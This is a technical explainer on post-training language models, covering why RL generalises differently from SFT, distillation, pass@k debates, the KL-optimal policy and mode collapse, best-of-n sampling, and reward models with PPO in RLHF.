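Together, these studies suggest that narrow demonstrations explain most of SFT's failure to generalise, and they leave little support for the idea that the loss itself is the cause. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes changing the data, by filtering the SFT examples used to train models that handle both images and text.

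### When the model is already better than its demonstrations

Better data is not always available. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used a language model to generate tasks in nine domains and controlled the difficulty through factors such as the number of commands a task needs. Each task comes with a self-contained software environment and a verifier that tests the result.

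They then had another model inspect the tasks. It classified 76.4% of the original verifiers as too weak to ensure a correct solution, and 10.9% of the tasks as giving away the answer. After repairs and removals, 13,565 tasks remained. RL on the repaired tasks raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, from 20.5% to 29.6%, compared with 27.3% after RL on the unrepaired version.

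The training also helped outside the terminal benchmarks. With access to the same tools, the model's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Ivison and colleagues noticed that it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. The larger Qwen 3.6 27B did not show the smaller model's gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its score went from 43.6% to 43.9%, well within the margin of error.

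The results for SFT were different. Ivison and colleagues ran SFT on about 16,500 demonstrations generated by Qwen 3.6 27B, and on a mixture of about 327,000 that also included data from earlier projects. They ran these tests with an older version of their software, so the starting scores differ from those above. Terminal-Bench Lite is an easier benchmark of the same kind.

| Model and training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
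|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| + smaller SFT set | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| + larger SFT set | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| + smaller SFT set | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| + larger SFT set | 16.4 | 7.9 |

The larger set lowered Qwen 3.5 9B's score on the Lite benchmark by more than 10 points and made no clear difference on 2.1. The same data more than doubled the Lite score of the older, weaker Qwen 3 8B. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the teacher models behind the earlier datasets, such as DeepSeek V3.2, were too weak to improve Qwen 3.5.

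That explanation seems plausible for the larger set but fits the smaller one less well, because Qwen 3.6 27B is a much better terminal agent than its student. The drop with the smaller set is also only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be noise. About half of those 16,500 demonstrations were failed attempts, which Ivison and colleagues deliberately left in, and they say better SFT data might still help. Their experiment is good evidence that a capable model can get worse by copying whatever data is available, but weaker evidence about the effect of the best possible demonstrations.

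### Learning from a stronger model

Imitation can be the better choice when a developer has a much stronger teacher model. DeepSeek's R1 report (2025) compared two ways to improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME problems after large-scale RL, and 72.6% after SFT on responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). Distillation still depended on RL, because that is how DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce those responses. The result suggests applying RL to a large model and then training smaller ones on its responses.

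Ordinary distillation is off-policy, so the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects this. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. For each token $y_t$, the student receives the signal

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is negative when the student was more confident in the token than the teacher. Suppose that the student correctly works out that two hours after 14:35 is 16:35, then adds 50 minutes and writes 17:15. A verifier returns 0 for the whole response, but the teacher's probabilities are low mainly at the wrong digit, so the student finds out where it went wrong. This is DAgger's approach, with the teacher model as the expert.

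The signals add up to the negative reverse KL divergence from student to teacher when averaged over the student's responses. So on-policy distillation maximises the penalised objective with zero reward and the teacher as the reference policy. The student learns entirely from the KL term, which in RLHF only limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared on-policy distillation with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained by ordinary distillation. RL raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in about a tenth of the computing time, not counting the computation needed to create the teacher. The Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra recipes also end with on-policy distillation, but their teachers are specialist models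 trained with RL. These recipes therefore use a reward to create the skills and imitation to combine them.

### Does a verifier reward create new abilities?

The distillation results raise the question of what RL against a verifier can teach a model without a stronger teacher. The model might learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

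To tell these apart, researchers let the model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a large k, the score depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve at all.

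Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model (one that has only been pretrained) solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover repeatedly. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained with RLVR. The RLVR models had higher pass@k at small k on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The same trend appeared in code and visual reasoning. In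 one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

They also checked whether the result could be misleading. A model that tries hundreds of times may guess a numerical answer, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Guessed code is also very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. RLVR makes outputs less varied, so they raised the RLVR model's sampling temperature to match the base model's variety, but this closed only part of the performance gap. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, even though one might expect a penalty for drifting from the base model to preserve its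 range.

From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR finds reasoning paths the base model already has, and is limited by the base model's abilities. Distillation didn't have this limit in their tests. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker evidence for the same pattern. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, RL left pass@64 at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%, a difference of one problem.

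The crossover seems solid for the models tested, but the conclusion about abilities is more open to dispute, partly because a model that fails in a finite number of attempts may still be able to solve the problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. RLVR may therefore have made some solutions very rare without removing them. For the same reason, a base model's repeated failures don't prove that it could never have solved a problem.

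It is also unclear when a base model should count as already having an ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then gets the whole solution right once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model succeeds about 11% of the time. Formally, RL has only reweighted a response that the base model could produce, but in practice nobody would have seen the base model produce it, so it seems reasonable to call the result a new ability.

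An ordinary RL run on hard problems can't make this jump directly, because a problem that the model never solves gives it no successes to reinforce. In the TMAX training, all 32 attempts failed on roughly 40% of the sampled tasks, and these tasks contributed nothing to the update, so the choice and order of problems could matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

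*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and kept a KL penalty throughout. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of k, and solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed to solve in every attempt. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weak, and stayed flat or shrank on some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong.

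This suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and code, which Qwen models train on heavily before RL, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL added logic puzzles that its starting model was bad at. But that model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL's success doesn't show what the same training would do for an ordinary base model. The TMAX results don't settle the matter either. Ivison and colleagues say that their training teaches new capabilities, and the jump on AIME is large, but they don't report pass@k for the model before and after RL.

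On current evidence, short RLVR runs in familiar domains mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Longer training on a wider range of problems can probably add new ones, though few studies have tested this well.

### Which conditions favour each method?

Imitation is the better choice when the model rarely succeeds by itself. Chu and colleagues tried RL on the text card game without any SFT first, and every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. Lin and colleagues' models also struggled to earn any reward until they had ten steps of SFT. But too much imitation can also make RL ineffective. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint with far too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new rule.

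The demonstrations also need to be better than what the model already writes, and varied enough to cover the changes it will meet in use. A stronger model is often the cheapest source of such demonstrations. Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, but if the developer can get them, on-policy distillation looks like the better option.

Reward optimisation makes more sense than imitation when the model succeeds some of the time, the verifier is reliable, and no better teacher is available. Developers of the strongest models never have a better teacher. With human feedback, it also helps that people can often recognise a good response they would struggle to write.

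The choice also depends on how people will use the model. Someone who asks a chatbot one question sees one answer, so pass@1 matters most, and RLVR clearly improves it. A program that can generate hundreds of solutions and test them all benefits more from coverage, so a base model or a distilled one may be better.

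## What does the KL penalty make the best policy look like?

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Its formula uses the reference policy, the reward and β to give the probability that the best possible policy assigns to each response. Training only approximates this policy, but the formula helps to distinguish the effects of the objective from those of imperfect training.

### Deriving the KL-optimal policy

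Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. With both terms written as sums over responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

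Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator summed to one over all responses. They don't, so call their total Z and divide by it:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

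Substituting this distribution back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second lowers the score unless π equals $\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$, the KL-optimal policy, is the unique best policy, with a score of β log Z. Maximising reward minus the penalty is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to $\pi_\beta$.

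*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this identity for any reward with an upper limit. The identity also covers networks that cannot represent $\pi_\beta$ exactly. The best policy such a network can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence to $\pi_\beta$.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

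Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses that are 100 tokens long. But Z cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, and DPO relies on this.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy can give only three responses to the train question. It writes just the time with probability 0.7, a line of working with probability 0.2 and a full explanation with probability 0.1. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

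At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. These add up to Z = 1.98, and dividing by Z gives about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. KL is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| β | Bare time | Line of working | Full explanation | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
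| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, always writing the full explanation gets the maximum reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so its objective is 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.40, and the optimal policy scores β log Z = 0.68.

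Dymetman proves that each KL-optimal policy also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy with the same expected reward. On this prompt, no policy can average a reward of 1.02 with less than 0.34 nats of drift. Varying β therefore traces a curve of the best trade-offs between reward and drift, and a developer who measures both can in principle compare a trained policy with that curve.

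### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The KL-optimal policy has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the KL-optimal policy as the posterior.

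For this to be literally true, the rewards must be logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every reward gives −2, −1 and 0 without changing the optimum. At β = 1, their exponentials are likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can be read as the probabilities that an annotator would approve each response. The KL-optimal policy is then the reference policy's distribution over responses, given that the annotator approved. Halving β squares each likelihood, as if a second annotator had independently approved as well.

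On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit is that it separates the choice of which distribution the developer wants from the choice of how to approximate it. Either choice can cause a bad result, and the two need different fixes. The approximation doesn't have to involve training. For example, a program can sample from the reference policy and discard unacceptable responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

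Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, they say, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also point to methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a KL divergence and work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation.

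The mathematics is sound, but that conclusion seems too strong. Developers have since trained useful reasoning models without any KL penalty, and a training run can stop long before it reaches a degenerate optimum. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in an earlier RLHF experiment.

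### Rewards that only accept or reject

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. Let a be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. Its success rate μ therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

The penalty and the reward together multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β). A success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. At β = 0.5, multiplying by 7.39 raises the odds to 1.85, which is a success rate of about 65%.

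| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Largest KL at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% | 4.61 |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | over 99.99% | 0.11 |

At β = 0.001 the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. The optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on accepted responses for any prompt that the reference policy has a realistic chance of solving.

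The same β leads to very different optimal success rates depending on the prompt and the starting model. Dymetman calculates that a 90% target requires β = 0.23 if the starting success rate is 10%, and β = 0.45 if it is 50%. He suggests that developers choose the target rate, estimate the starting rate from samples, and calculate β from both. This seems more informative than reusing one value of β across models, though a single β would still give different success rates on the easy and hard prompts in a training set.

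As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on acceptance, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every rejected response. Its KL divergence from the reference is −log a, the value in the last column. Even with a success rate of one in a thousand, the optimum's KL divergence is at most 6.9 nats. If a policy starts at 20% accuracy on a prompt and ends with a KL divergence of 5 nats on that prompt, it has moved much further than perfect accuracy required.

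### What the optimum leaves unchanged

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. This rarely occurs, since language models normally give every token some positive probability. Rare responses are a more practical problem. The base model solves the ten-step problem described earlier once in ten billion attempts. At β = 0.001, the exact optimal policy would solve it almost every time, but a small β doesn't make the solution any easier to find by sampling during training.

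The optimal policy also preserves the ratios between accepted responses. Suppose again that the reference policy answers "17:25" half the time, "5:25 pm" 10% of the time and the incorrect "17:15" 40% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives these answers about 76%, 15% and 8% of the time. As β approaches zero, the first two approach 83% and 17%. The ratio between the two correct answers stays at five to one whatever the value of β.

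At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the success rate rises on every training prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves, so pass@k rises for every k. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@k fell after RLVR, and in one of their runs pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The exact optimum cannot explain the fall on training problems, so the cause must be something else, such as a missing penalty, the limits of the network or the way it learns.

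### Is the objective designed to collapse?

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its outputs on one or a few of the many good responses available. A common explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this reason. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues dispute this explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). They point out that the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A flexible enough model can match all the peaks under either form of KL. They therefore ask whether the target itself, the KL-optimal policy, is diverse.

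To answer this, they compare any two responses at the optimum. Z cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy but one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate enough to justify that. If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, so a correct answer that started out rare stays rare relative to a common correct answer.

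When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response comes out ahead. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

For the bare time and the full explanation in the three-response example, this value of β is 2/ln 7, or about 1.03, which is why the two have nearly equal probabilities at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a small simulation with two good regions, which scored 0.75 and 1.0. According to the formula, the policy's preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

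Replacing the penalty with a forward KL penalty, from reference to policy, does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policies form a different family, but responses with equal rewards still keep their reference proportions. Maximising reward under this penalty is also not equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence to a fixed target, so the usual description of forward KL as mass-covering does not apply.

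*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too. Both results follow from the same formula. But a response with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice, so GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability, is more useful.

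The argument is convincing for graded rewards and small β. For verifiers, "designed to mode collapse" is an overstatement, because the optimum produces correct answers in the same proportions relative to each other as the reference policy does, whether that policy spreads them widely or favours a few.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, the program picks as an anchor z the one with the highest reference probability. Each good response y then receives the reward

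$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

and the others keep their original reward. The bonus for being rare exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for common responses. At β = 0.5, with "17:25" as the anchor, the reward for "5:25 pm" rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × ln 5 = 1.80. At the new optimum both correct answers have a probability of 47%, and the wrong one has 5%.

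GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in chemical models that propose molecules, without a separate measure of diversity. But its exact target gives every accepted response the same probability, whether it is a clear explanation or a page of gibberish that happens to end in "17:25", and there are vastly more ways to write gibberish. The ordinary optimum is fluent partly because it keeps the reference model's proportions. A run that starts from a fluent model and samples its own responses may never get near the gibberish, which would explain why MARA can work. Still, MARA depends on a verifier or threshold that rejects bad writing as well as wrong answers.

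Other proposals change the anchor instead. *SAGE* reshapes the reference policy using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning. It keeps a penalty because removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL penalty makes the policy imitate the reference's full distribution, when the concern is only to keep valid alternatives from disappearing.

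### Why trained models can narrow further

The optimal policy can be diverse but still hard to reach in training. With no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly scores 1, including one that only writes "17:25". A penalty breaks the tie, but only slightly when β is small. In the time-format example, a policy that keeps both correct formats in their original proportions has a KL divergence of 0.51, while one that keeps only "17:25" has a KL divergence of 0.69. At β = 0.001, their objectives differ by only 0.00018, which training noise could easily outweigh.

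Training also pushes the policy toward the common answer. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per response, the expected policy-gradient update to each score is the response's probability times its advantage. Both correct formats have an advantage of +0.4, but "17:25" gets an update of 0.20 and "5:25 pm" only 0.04, so the gap between them grows. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer loop. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the benefit of being common. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference, not to counteract collapse.

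Dymetman adds that a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. A network can easily learn to write one correct response, but producing all correct responses in the right proportions requires coordinated choices at every token. When β is small, a gain in success rate outweighs any loss of variety, so the best policy the network can represent may produce only a narrow range of responses.

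Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, but the policy conditions each token only on the one before. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The policy of the same type with the best forward KL covered the accepted sequences much better, but it passed the verifier only 39% of the time, so a developer might well prefer the narrow one. A transformer can condition on all earlier tokens and wouldn't have this limitation. Dymetman presents the wider claim about language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

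Experiments on small models fit the view that the penalty preserves whatever variety the reference has. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several values of β and compared the penalty with replay, which reuses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the initial policy had a diversity score of 0.91. Training with β = 0.3 gave a score of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, while replay gave 0.56 and 79.7%. On MathIR, the same penalty gave a diversity score of only 0.10 and cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while replay reached 81.6% with a score of 0.04. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy's odds of success are only 28 times the reference's, which may be too small an increase for a model that starts with a very low success rate.

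### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can also improve on the reference policy without training it. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Instead of β, n controls how far the output distribution moves from the reference.

To find the KL divergence, rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If there are no ties and no single response has a noticeable share of the probability, u is spread evenly under the reference policy. The best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

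$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula is an upper bound when ties are possible or some responses are common. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Drift grows slowly with n, but the compute needed for each answer grows in proportion to n.

In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns the bare time only if all four draws are bare times, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. It returns the line of working with probability 0.42 and the full explanation with probability 0.34. The expected reward is 1.10 and the KL divergence is 0.47, below the bound of 0.64. The KL-optimal policy with the same expected reward (β ≈ 0.90) has a KL divergence of 0.42. Best-of-4 is slightly less efficient here, but it needs no training and no choice of β.

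With an accept-or-reject verifier and random choice among ties, best-of-n gives the same distribution as the KL-optimal policy at a matching β. Best-of-n returns an accepted response whenever it draws at least one, and it preserves the reference proportions among accepted responses and among rejected ones. For a model with a 20% success rate, best-of-5 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, which matches the KL-optimal policy at β ≈ 0.475. Its KL divergence is 0.52, while the bound gives 0.81. As n grows, the bound rises without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

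## How does RLHF with a reward model and PPO work?

After fitting a reward model to human comparisons, developers run a loop that samples responses from the policy, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and updates the policy with PPO. The loop uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how well a half-written response will turn out.

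### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers ask annotators to compare responses because people are bad at giving consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found this in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and asked annotators to choose the best of four responses instead. For InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking contained up to 36 pairs.

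The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a score r and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the annotator's choice:

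$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an annotator prefers a train-question answer that shows its working to one that gives only the time, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance of this choice, so the loss is 0.37. The gradient raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, each with a weight of 0.31, the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17 and the weight 0.69, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. If 75% of annotators prefer the answer with working, the loss is lowest when that answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other.

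The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. InstructGPT's developers therefore shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. A single score per response can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this. Reward models trained this way predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of choices by other annotators. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time,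 so the reward models predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would, but were still wrong on many individual comparisons.

### Scoring a response and subtracting the penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives each complete response one score. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. They read the score at the token that ends the response. The reward model has not learned to score text without this token, so they gave unfinished responses a fixed score of −1.

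The KL penalty can be split between tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a response of T tokens, the reward at token t is

$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

where the last term adds the score at the final token only. Suppose the policy answers the train question with "17:25", written as three tokens and an end token, and the reward model gives it 1. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05. If the policy makes the token "25" about 7.4 times as likely as the reference does, the log-ratio is 2.0 and the penalty on that token is 0.10. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does earns a small bonus, as the end token does here:

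| Token | Log-ratio | Penalty or bonus | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| : | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| end | −0.2 | +0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The rewards add up to 0.89, which is the score (1) minus the penalty (β times the total log-ratio of 2.2). Each token's reward includes the penalty for its own log-ratio, and the final token's reward also includes the score.

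### Estimating advantages with a value model

The policy gradient needs an advantage for each token. Giving every token the final score minus a baseline would be correct on average but noisy, since it would credit the colon in "17:25" as much as the digits. PPO instead uses the value model, whose output $V_t$ predicts the total reward still to come, given the text before token t. The one-step error is the amount by which this prediction turns out too low after one more token:

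$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

After the final token, V is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) also discounts later rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues and Huang and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which removes the discount.

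In the example, suppose the value model predicts 0.5 until the policy has written "25", and 0.9 after that.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| : | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| end | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0, most of the credit goes to "25", the token at which the prediction rose. This is misleading if the value model is inaccurate. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the reward received from that token on, minus the prediction. This estimate is noisier, but errors in later predictions don't affect it. Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95.

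The value model learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The target is usually the old prediction plus the advantage, so it also depends on λ.

### The clipped update

Sampling text is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. Ziegler and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both made four passes over each one, so every update after the first is slightly off-policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

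$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy, the version that wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1. Maximising the average of $\rho_t A_t$ would keep pushing the ratio up or down for as long as training reused the batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximise a clipped version:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

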